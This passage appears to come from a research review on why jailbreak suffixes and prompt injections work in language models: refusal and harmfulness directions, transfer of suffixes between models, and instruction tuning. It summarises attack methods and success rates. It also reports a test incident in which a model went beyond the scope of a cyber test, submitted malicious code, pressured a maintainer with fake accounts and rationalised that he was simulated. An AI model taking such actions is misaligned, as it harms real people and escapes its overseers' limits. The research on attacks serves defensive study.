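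This may not happen in chatbots. A monitor learns from labels, which may favour narrow shortcuts, as Li and colleagues found with images, so a chatbot's features may be quite different. Information in a BERT classifier also flows both forwards and backwards, so a suffix can alter the activations of the request before it, unlike in a chatbot. Researchers would have to repeat the search for shared neurons in chat models to know whether a similar shortcut lies behind their refusals.

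### Strange strings with familiar effects

*Between the Bars* (2024) suggests that the fault reading and the feature reading could both be right, about different stages. The study compared optimized strings with very similar strings that did not have their effect. According to reading notes by chrisg777, the researchers made the comparison strings by replacing each token in an optimized string with its nearest neighbour, the token that the model represents most similarly. The model assigned the optimized strings much lower probability than even these neighbours. When an algorithm sorted the model's activations into two groups without labels, the groups largely matched the two kinds of string.

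So the strings lie far outside anything the model normally reads. The rough meaning of their tokens does not explain why they work, since the neighbours shared that meaning. According to the notes, the strings also often contained tokens that the model had probably seen only rarely in training, as did the optimized prompts that Melamed and colleagues studied.

The separation into two groups is weaker evidence than it may seem. A model's activations reflect what it is about to write, and only one set of strings made the model produce harmful text. The algorithm may have detected that difference in the replies, which would exist even if both sets of strings were equally strange.

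Other results in *Between the Bars* suggest that the strings' effects are quite orderly. The strings were similar in meaning to the output they produced. The researchers also used what they had learned from the activations to steer the model. They could make it more or less likely to give in to a string, and could make it answer harmful requests without one. This steering relies on a change that the strings have in common, which would not exist if each string disrupted the network in its own way. The study concludes that the strings are "bugs" that induce "features", meaning that the model processes such unusual input wrongly but ends up in a recognizable and controllable state.

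This description fits the findings on the refusal direction well. The optimized suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied was gibberish, yet along that direction it left the model in about the same state as a harmless request does. The description also shows why it is risky to infer from a strange string that the model has learned something strange. The suffix's success is evidence of a weakness in the model's refusals, but it reveals little about whether the model responds properly to ordinary requests.

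The analogy may be too simple because it assumes one lock. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a prompt would get past its refusals. The classifiers were accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on but generalized poorly to other kinds, so different attacks seem to work through different mechanisms. The researchers then used the classifiers to choose changes to the activations. Changes based on classifiers that could detect curved boundaries affected compliance more strongly and reliably than those based on classifiers limited to straight ones. A single direction in activation space is linear, so it would miss some of the structure that curved boundaries capture.

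That result is compatible with the evidence from the 13 models, because many mechanisms could act on refusal through the same direction or bypass it. But it limits how far findings about optimized suffixes generalise to other ways of getting past a refusal, such as a long invented story that gets the model to role-play. The detailed evidence about suffixes also comes largely from models with around two billion weights, and Arditi and colleagues warn that even their broader findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

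## Whether the model still recognises a harmful request when it complies

A suffix that stops a refusal could work in two ways that give the user the same answer. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may represent it as harmful just as before, but its reply no longer depends on that representation.

If a string made a model process a request for a bomb in the same way as a request for a cake, the model would lose some understanding for that one reply, because anyone who understands the two requests can tell them apart. If the model still tells them apart but complies anyway, it hasn't lost that understanding. The fault is that recognising the difference doesn't lead it to refuse.

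### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The published findings seem to conflict. With the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, the activation before the reply was about as similar to the refusal direction as it is for a harmless request, which could mean that the model no longer recognised the request as harmful. But *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023), as Arditi and colleagues summarise it, identified a representation of harmfulness, distinct from refusal, that suffixes did not significantly alter. Amplifying this representation made models refuse harmful requests more often, even when a jailbreak came with them, so it could still affect the reply if it was strong enough.

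The two results contradict each other only if harmfulness and refusal are the same thing inside a model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are the same in versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens, after the model has read the request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

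Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly answered or refused it. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the template had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so moving an activation along one changes its component along the other by about a tenth as much. A suffix could therefore remove most of the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

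Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions mean different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table gives their example answers.

| The user wants to make | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
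|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. The bomb example suggests that the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, and the model already answered "No" about the cake. In a discussion of their results, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers. They added that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal.

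The evidence about the harmfulness direction is better. Adding it produces a refusal in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, and a preference for particular words could not explain both. Both responses are appropriate when a request is harmful.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, both older findings can be correct, because Zou's group measured harmfulness and Arditi and colleagues measured refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally produced a weak refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. They also built a classifier that uses the model's activations to detect harmful prompts. It flagged 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety monitor. For most of these prompts, the model seems to have represented the request as harmful and complied anyway.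 The other quarter could be cases where it did not represent the request as harmful, or errors by the classifier.

### What a suffix cannot change

For suffixes, the network's design provides part of the answer. A suffix cannot change the activations at the words before it, so any representation of harm at the last word of the request is still there when the model complies.

This does not settle whether the model understood the whole message. In the burglary example, the user goes on to ask only how to keep burglars out, so a model that answers has understood the user correctly, yet the representation of harm at the first request stays in place. To find out how a model interprets the whole message, researchers have to measure harmfulness at the last token of the suffix or later. A finding that suffixes leave harmfulness intact is uninformative if it was measured at the last word of the original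 request, because the suffix cannot change the representation there.

### Features for harm and features for refusal

A direction calculated from averages may combine several things. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for more specific features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, as Gorton and Lewis did with image classifiers, and picked features that aligned with the refusal direction and had a large estimated effect on the first word of a refusal.

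Yeo and colleagues repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. They classified the features that turned up in every category, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, as refusal features, and the rest, which were specific to some categories, as harm features. They then suppressed the harm features to test whether these drive the refusal features. This reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random sets a hundred times as large. It also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Both models therefore seem to use information about the kind of harm when they refuse, which a classifier that only reads activations could not show.

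Yeo and colleagues next examined harmful requests reworded to look harmless. They had GPT-4o turn each one back into an openly harmful request, and measured how much weaker the features were in the disguised version. They used only requests that the model answered when disguised and refused when openly harmful.

| Model | Disguise worked: refusal features | Disguise worked: harm features | Disguise failed: refusal features | Disguise failed: harm features |
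|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −73% | −49% | −18% | −30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40% | −10% | −10% | −5% |

When Llama complied with a disguised harmful request, its harm features weakened by 10% and its refusal features by 40%. This suggests that Llama still detects the harm when it complies. In Gemma, the harm features weakened by 50%, so Gemma may have partly failed to detect the harm. But they weakened by 30% even when Gemma refused, so a 30% loss is not enough to make it comply.

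These figures are less certain because of how Yeo and colleagues sorted the features. They would have counted a general feature for "this is harmful" as a refusal feature, because it would appear in all seven categories. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did, which gives the sorting some independent support. But a general representation of harm could still exist alongside the specific ones, and if it weakened, that would look like a loss of refusal.

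A second experiment seems to offer only weak evidence of recognition. Yeo and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, then applied it to disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. For Llama, it labelled 97% of them harmful. However, a classifier that used random features labelled 99% of them harmful, and the test included no harmless requests to check whether the classifiers would label everything harmful.

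The optimized gibberish suffixes that Yeo and colleagues tried did not work on either model, so their study provides little evidence about gibberish. They instead used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire, which weakened the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, suppressing the harm features had much less effect when the suffix's key word was present. The word may have cut the connection between harm and refusal, or there may have been little refusal left to suppress.

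### Both failures in one model

Which failure occurs seems to depend on the attack as much as on the model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three readable attacks. They left out optimized suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. When a prompt asked the model to play a character, the harmfulness signal stayed strong and the refusal signal fell. When a prompt hid the request in computer code, both signals fell to nearly the level of harmless requests.

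When requests were reworded to conceal their purpose, the harmfulness signal dropped below zero and the refusal signal was strong, yet the model complied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction determines whether a model refuses.

A model also appears able to miss the harm in a request, recognise it while answering, and keep writing. When Chua and colleagues measured the two signals again during the answer, both had risen for the role-play and reworded prompts to about the level of other harmful answers. Some of this rise is unsurprising because the model was by then processing its own harmful text. The researchers also took each measurement at the token where that kind of attack gave the strongest signal.

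Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are clearly separate only in some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. Yeo and colleagues selected their features in the same model by comparing them with a refusal direction from layer 11. At that depth, a feature close to the refusal direction is probably also close to the harmfulness direction. This is another reason to treat Yeo and colleagues' division into harm and refusal features as approximate.

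### A case without a trigger

Models can also act against their own stated assessment of harm without a string optimized to make them do so. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

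Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with simulated tools. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run.

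Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though it may have suspected that it was being tested. The size of the gap depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real.

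In both the replay and the trigger cases, a model can produce the right judgement without that judgement controlling what it does, but the evidence is different. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness in the activations from which the model went on to comply. Järviniemi and colleagues asked their questions separately from the task, and a question about harm makes the model consider harm. Its answer therefore shows that it could make the judgement from the information it had, but not that it did so while attacking. Across the models, they reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked.

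In the runs with all 16 additions, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step, and as the task went on it increasingly replied that the maintainer was simulated. It often gave bad reasons, such as that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suggest that training which rewards finishing tasks may have encouraged it, though they had no access to the training details. So the replay probably mixes the two failures. The model had a correct judgement available but did not act on it, and then gradually replaced it with a false one.

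Nothing suggests that meaningless features caused the attacks. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, attacks fell from all runs to 3 of 25. Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit prohibition, but it did not act on facts from which a person would have inferred the same prohibition. A nonsense suffix has nearly the opposite effect, because the model abandons a restriction it normally follows even though the message gives it no reason to.

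### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability that someone has, from performance, what they do with it on a given occasion. A tired fluent speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence without having forgotten any grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine may do worse than a person on a test even though it has the same underlying ability, because something about the test keeps it from using that ability.

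A successful trigger suffix shows that a model performs badly on requests with that suffix. To conclude that the model never grasped what makes a request harmful, we would also have to rule out that it understands this but the suffix keeps it from using that understanding.

The objection needs evidence of competence from outside the failed task, because otherwise one could excuse any failure as a lapse in performance. The experiments on directions and features supply some. If adding the harmfulness direction changes a model's answer about a cake, and suppressing features for particular harms weakens its refusals, the model is using something that works like a concept of harm. But that concept could be narrower than a person's. The tests mostly used requests with obvious harms, and a representation that separates bombs from cakes may fail when the harm depends on who is asking and why.

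A model's ability to recognise a harmful request seems to be little use as a safeguard if the model complies anyway. Developers train models to refuse so that people do not get dangerous help, and someone who gets it is no less dangerous because the model's activations marked the request as harmful. In the AISI case, Mythos 5 could have identified the attack as wrong, but that did not help the software maintainer. Compliance still does not show that a model failed to understand that a request was harmful, because a safeguard can fail for reasons other than ignorance, some of which are easier to fix.

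If the model still detects the harm, developers can try to restore the link between that detection and the reply. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful requests, both before and during the reply. This reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. The training included ordinary examples of refusals too, which may account for part of the improvement.

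Such a repair relies on the harmfulness signal being present, and attacks that hide a request in code already weaken that signal before the reply begins. Nakkiran's image experiments suggest a further difficulty, since he obtained a different kind of adversarial example just by changing what the search rewarded. Current suffixes come from searches that reward compliance, so their effect on the harmfulness signal is incidental. If refusals depended on that signal, the same searches would start to select for strings that suppress it.

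## Comparisons across models: which triggers transfer and which do not

Most experiments on model internals examine one network at a time, so they do not show whether a suffix exploits something language models generally learn or a quirk of one set of weights. Trying the suffix on other models is a simple check. A suffix that exploits a quirk of one network should fail on the others, while one that exploits a pattern in ordinary text should work on most models trained on similar text.

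Triggers would also transfer if they had hidden meaning. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the model's representation of a trigger for racist output was close to those of racist sentences, including some that the search had not used. It suggested that the model continues from the trigger as it would from meaningful text. But the search had selected the trigger because it made racist text likely, so the trigger might have ended up near such text even without hidden meaning.

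### Models that behave alike

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a short proof that limits what we can infer from transfer. Suppose a network represents an input $x$ as a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network represents the same input as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights $Q^T w$. Its output is

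$$(Q^T w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x),$$

so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any string that makes one fail makes the other fail too.

The same change $\delta$ to both networks' stored numbers alters the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For example, if the first network stores $(a, b)$, the second stores $(b, a)$, and both output $a$, then adding 1 to the first stored number in each network changes only the first network's output.

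Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. They searched for activations, corresponding to no actual tokens, that made a language model comply with harmful requests, and these almost never worked on another model. Text suffixes did transfer, but very unevenly. They made suffixes for pairs of models that combine a language model with an image encoder, then tested them, without images, on 14 others. The same suffix could work for none of the requests on one model and all of them on another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model.

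Two networks that compute the same function fail on the same inputs, whether the cause is a fault in the networks or a feature in the data. Chat models that different groups have built from one pretrained model start with identical weights, so a suffix that works on several of them may exploit a fault they inherited. Transfer between models that different developers pretrained is better evidence that the suffix exploits a feature in the data, although superposition could still give those models similar faults.

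Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how alike 20 open models were. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and identified each prompt's neighbours, the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. They scored two models by dividing the number of prompt-neighbour pairs the models share by the number that occur in either. If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for a prompt, the overlap for that prompt is 50/150, or 0.33.

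They then tested 33 kinds of jailbreak. In every pair of very similar models, a prompt's strength on one model predicted fairly well whether it would succeed on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar models. To test whether similarity helps cause transfer, they trained one model in each of three pairs on the other's replies to harmless requests. In one pair, the overlap between the models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks and optimized suffixes transferred better in all three pairs after the training.

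Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' shared representations, not just a gap in safety training. The training experiment shows that models can come to share weaknesses without sharing any examples of how to handle harmful requests. But training one model to imitate another's replies makes the two behave alike as well as represent prompts alike, and the proof by Gupta and colleagues requires only similar behaviour. Many of the 33 jailbreaks also used readable text, such as role-play, which could transfer simply because both models understood it.

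### Thirteen chat models from 2023 and 2024

After the early reports of suffixes that worked on several companies' chatbots, it was easy to believe that such strings worked on nearly everything. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion weights, among them versions of Llama 2, Gemma, Vicuna and Starling. They measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully:

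$$\Delta = \max(0,\; S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}})$$

Subtracting the rate of harmful answers without a trigger matters because some models comply without one. Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of one set of requests without a trigger, so a rate of 40% with a trigger would be a rise of only 8 percentage points.

Meade and colleagues first made triggers for the combinations of models that had produced the best transfer in the 2023 work. Some of these triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling. This test was lenient because it used the same requests as the search. They reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

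They next made triggers directly for the six preference-trained models in the group. No trigger worked consistently on the models it wasn't made for. Triggers did not even transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which come from the same developer. If those triggers exploited a pattern in shared training data, we would expect them to work on both versions.

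Often, though, the triggers had very little effect even on the models they were made for. Triggers made for the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points. When the researchers searched for triggers against both versions at once, two of the three results produced no harmful answers from either. If a trigger fails on its own target, we can't use it to test whether other models share the target's weaknesses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the search was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the models had different weaknesses. Meade and colleagues say only that transferable triggers are hard to find reliably, not that none exist.

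### Example answers and preferences

The same study compared models that learned to refuse only from example answers with models that also learned from preferences between answers. Without triggers, some models in the first group seemed about as safe as those in the second. Averaged over five sets of harmful requests, three models that the researchers trained on example answers gave harmful answers to 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of requests. Of the models also trained on preferences, Llama2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to none and Starling-7B-β to 1.0%.

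The groups differed greatly in how vulnerable they were to triggers. Searches against the models trained on examples succeeded sooner and produced triggers that increased harmful answers more. Triggers optimized on other models also transferred to several of these models, but hardly ever to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling. Triggers optimized on the example-trained models also worked on very different kinds of requests that were not used in the search, such as requests for hate speech.

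The most informative case is the model with the 0.2% rate, which Meade and colleagues made by training the pretrained Llama 2 on conversations with answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. It learned to refuse ordinary requests almost exactly as the chat model does, but it did not acquire the chat model's resistance to triggers. Two models can therefore respond alike to nearly every request a person would write and still differ on strings that only a search would find. This fits the idea that similar-looking refusals can depend on different features.

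It is less clear that preferences were responsible, because Llama2-7B-Chat and its imitator differed in the amount and content of their safety training as well as in the method. Later results also count against a simple rule that training on preferences makes models more resistant. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025; published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026) found that suffixes carried over between requests most often in a Qwen model whose training had included preferences, and less often in Vicuna, which was trained only on example answers.

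### What distinguishes the suffixes that carry over

Ball and colleagues mainly studied transfer between requests within one model. They used four chat models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B) and 100 harmful requests. For each model, they made 100 suffixes per request and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

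They related success to three quantities, measured just after the user's message. Let $r$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the activation for the request alone, and $a'$ the activation when a suffix follows. The request's refusal activation is $a \cdot r$. The suffix's push is $a \cdot r - a' \cdot r$, the amount by which it lowers that activation. The sideways shift is the length of the part of $a' - a$ perpendicular to $r$. If $r = (1, 0)$, $a = (5, 2)$ and $a' = (1, 5)$, the refusal activation is 5, the push is 4 and the sideways shift is 3.

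The table gives the results of their logistic regressions. Each figure is the change in the log odds of success when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. Figures in italics are not statistically significant.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the two requests | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Refusal activation, considered alone | *0.31* | −1.54 | *0.08* | *0.07* |
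| Push, considered alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Sideways shift, considered alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal activation, with the other two | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | *−0.18* |
| Push, with the other two | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift, with the other two | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

For Qwen, a coefficient of 2.59 means that increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^{2.59}$, or about 13. This would raise a suffix's chance of success from 1% to 12%. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity between requests would raise it to only 1.9%.

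Similarity in meaning was a weak predictor, accounting for at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and for less than 1% when Ball and colleagues measured it with a separate model instead of the one under attack. The three quantities together accounted for 69% in Qwen, 50% in Vicuna, 59% in Llama 2 and 19% in Llama 3.2. The weak effect of similarity is further evidence against hidden messages tailored to single requests. However, all 100 requests were harmful questions, so they may have varied too little in meaning for similarity to matter much.

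A request's refusal activation hardly mattered by itself in three of the models, but in two of those it mattered considerably once the regression included push. This may be because the activation that remains after a suffix is, by definition, the request's activation minus the push. If success depends on what remains, then among suffixes with equal push, requests that start with a higher refusal activation should be harder to break. When Ball and colleagues reworded requests to vary this activation, higher activation went with less success, as they expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

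The large effect of push explains less than it seems to, because the researchers measured refusal activation just before the reply began, and a suffix that works will nearly always have lowered it by then. Earlier work had shown with far fewer strings that successful suffixes act through the refusal direction, and the regression confirms this across many thousands. It does not show whether a string lowers refusal through a meaning, a statistical cue or a fault.

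Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. The push and the other two quantities predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but successes in the other direction were too rare to analyse. The asymmetry may arise because both models share a weakness but Llama 3.2 needs a stronger push. If so, a string can fail to transfer even when the second model has the feature or fault it exploits.

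### Larger and more recent models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides evidence on larger models in a somewhat different setting. The models acted as agents that could send emails or make payments for a user. The researchers hid a readable instruction in material the agent would read, such as a calendar entry, and surrounded it with optimized gibberish. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the instruction. The researchers optimized the gibberish for Qwen3-4B, kept cases in which it worked, and tried it unchanged on seven other models.

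| Model | Gibberish made for one task | Gibberish made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept part of their effect on a model from the same family with almost 60 times as many weights, but lost nearly all of it on most models from other developers. Size alone does not explain the failures. The pattern fits a weakness that comes from one developer's data or training methods better than it fits a message that any capable model could read. That weakness could be a meaningless feature or a shared fault. But some of the success within the Qwen family may be due to the readable instruction. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction without the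 gibberish succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four test environments and 20% in another, though almost never in the other two.

The low rates for the closed models may be due to training that changed the models so that the string no longer shifts the activations that govern their responses. Alternatively, the developers may run a separate filter that blocks text too improbable for a person to have written, in which case the models themselves could be as susceptible as before. Meade and colleagues largely left closed models out of their discussion because outsiders could not know what filters or patches the companies had added. Researchers can run an open-weight model without any filter and measure the refusal direction with and without the string, but only the developer can do this for a closed model.

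GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their successors may respond differently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that even the best-tested models remain breakable under sustained automated attack. Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts in the family of attacks that worked best against it, and robustness sometimes fell from one version to the next. Automated attacks can also use readable text, so a model can remain vulnerable to them even when gibberish has little effect on it. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, readable text written by another model got the agent to carry out the hidden instruction about 45% of the time, compared with about 24% for gibberish.

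### The string and the request

A transfer rate is an average over strings and requests, so different patterns of success can produce the same rate. Suppose researchers try ten suffixes on ten requests and 10 of the 100 combinations succeed. One suffix may have worked on every request, which would suggest that it acts on something general in the model. Or all ten suffixes may have worked on a single request, perhaps because the model barely refused it to begin with. In that case a random string might have worked just as well, and we learn little about the suffixes.

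Ball and colleagues found that some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes and that some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. To learn about the suffixes from transfer, researchers therefore need to use requests that the second model firmly refuses and to test random strings on that model too.

Even when a suffix transfers between models that different developers pretrained, the cause could be a meaning the models both learned for it, a statistical cue they both respond to, or a fault they share. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the second model may lack the weakness, may need a stronger trigger, or may be protected by a filter.

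## Training experiments: what instruction training adds to a pretrained model

Tests on finished models don't settle what the models learned or at which stage of training, but researchers can investigate this more directly by changing the training data. Suppose a model trained on meaningless instructions later follows real ones about as well as a model trained on real instructions. The first model can't have learned what instructions mean from instruction training, so it either learned that in pretraining or never learned it and succeeds for some other reason.

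### Selecting a style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that instruction training, which they call alignment, only teaches it which of its existing formats to use when responding to users. They named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a pretrained model can already write in the style of a forum post, a recipe, a quarrel or a helpful assistant, and instruction training selects the assistant's style.

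If that is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues trained a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 requests with carefully chosen answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People compared the model's answers to 300 new requests with those of other chatbots. They judged its answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, and in 43% with GPT-4. The model could also hold a coherent conversation, although none of its training examples was a conversation.

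The experiment shows that instruction training can be brief, but it doesn't show that the training conveys only a style. Brief training could also teach rules, just as a few sentences can teach an experienced card player the rules of a new game.

Refusing was harder to teach this way than answering. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the model declining all or part of a harmful request. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

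### Stripped-down definitions and wrong examples

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested what models learn from the instructions themselves. They trained a model with 770 million weights on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each task came with a written definition and one or two worked examples. In one experiment they removed the meaning from the definitions, keeping only the list of permitted answers for classification tasks and nothing for most other tasks. Models trained and tested with these reduced definitions did almost as well as models given the full ones.

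In another experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with one that had the right form but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained on correct examples performed slightly better.

Kung and Peng also compared the trained model with random guessing. Before training, only 27% of its answers to classification tasks were on the list of permitted answers, and 13% were correct. After training on one example per task, 97% were on the list and 43% were correct, about the same as the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted answer at random. They concluded that much of the improvement can come from learning the output format. With 200 examples per task, the model got 52% correct, so more training did teach it more than the format.

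Each experiment removed one source of information and left the other in place, which weakens the conclusion. People can often work out a task from two correct examples, and they can ignore a wrong example when the definition is clear. A model that understood its instructions might therefore have done just as well.

A model can also score below its ability because it doesn't follow the answer format. T0, an earlier instruction-trained model, got 34% right on the classification tasks, which is worse than guessing, but only 65% of its answers were on the list of permitted answers. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose from the list, it got 51% right.

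Instruction-trained models did use the content of instructions at test time. Their scores fell when the test included misleading examples. Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model trained on 52,000 varied instructions, scored 44.4 on tasks that require free text when it had the full definitions, and 34.8 when it had the stripped ones. The results therefore concern what training adds and are compatible with a model that uses its instructions. Kung and Peng tested no model with more than 7 billion weights and none trained with human feedback. They note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, but they did not study this.

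### Answers without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained two pretrained models on the answers from the LIMA dataset and left the instructions blank. In other runs, they kept the instructions but trained on a single narrow task. A language model then compared each version's responses with those of the same pretrained model trained normally on LIMA. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won, where 50% would mean equal quality.

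| Change to the pretrained model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Trained on answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Trained on school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Trained on Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

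The models trained on blank instructions could not learn which answer belongs to which instruction, yet they answered new requests nearly as well as the normally trained ones. Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations, that the wording of the chat template prompted the models to answer and that some training answers revealed the missing instructions. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the template with neutral letters lowered the Llama model's win rate only to 41.8%. Rewriting the roughly 10% of answers that began by restating the question left the OLMo result almost unchanged.

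They suggest that pretrained models can already match instructions with answers but give every suitable answer too low a probability to produce it. To test this, they checked how often

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{instruction}) > P(\text{answer}' \mid \text{instruction}),$$

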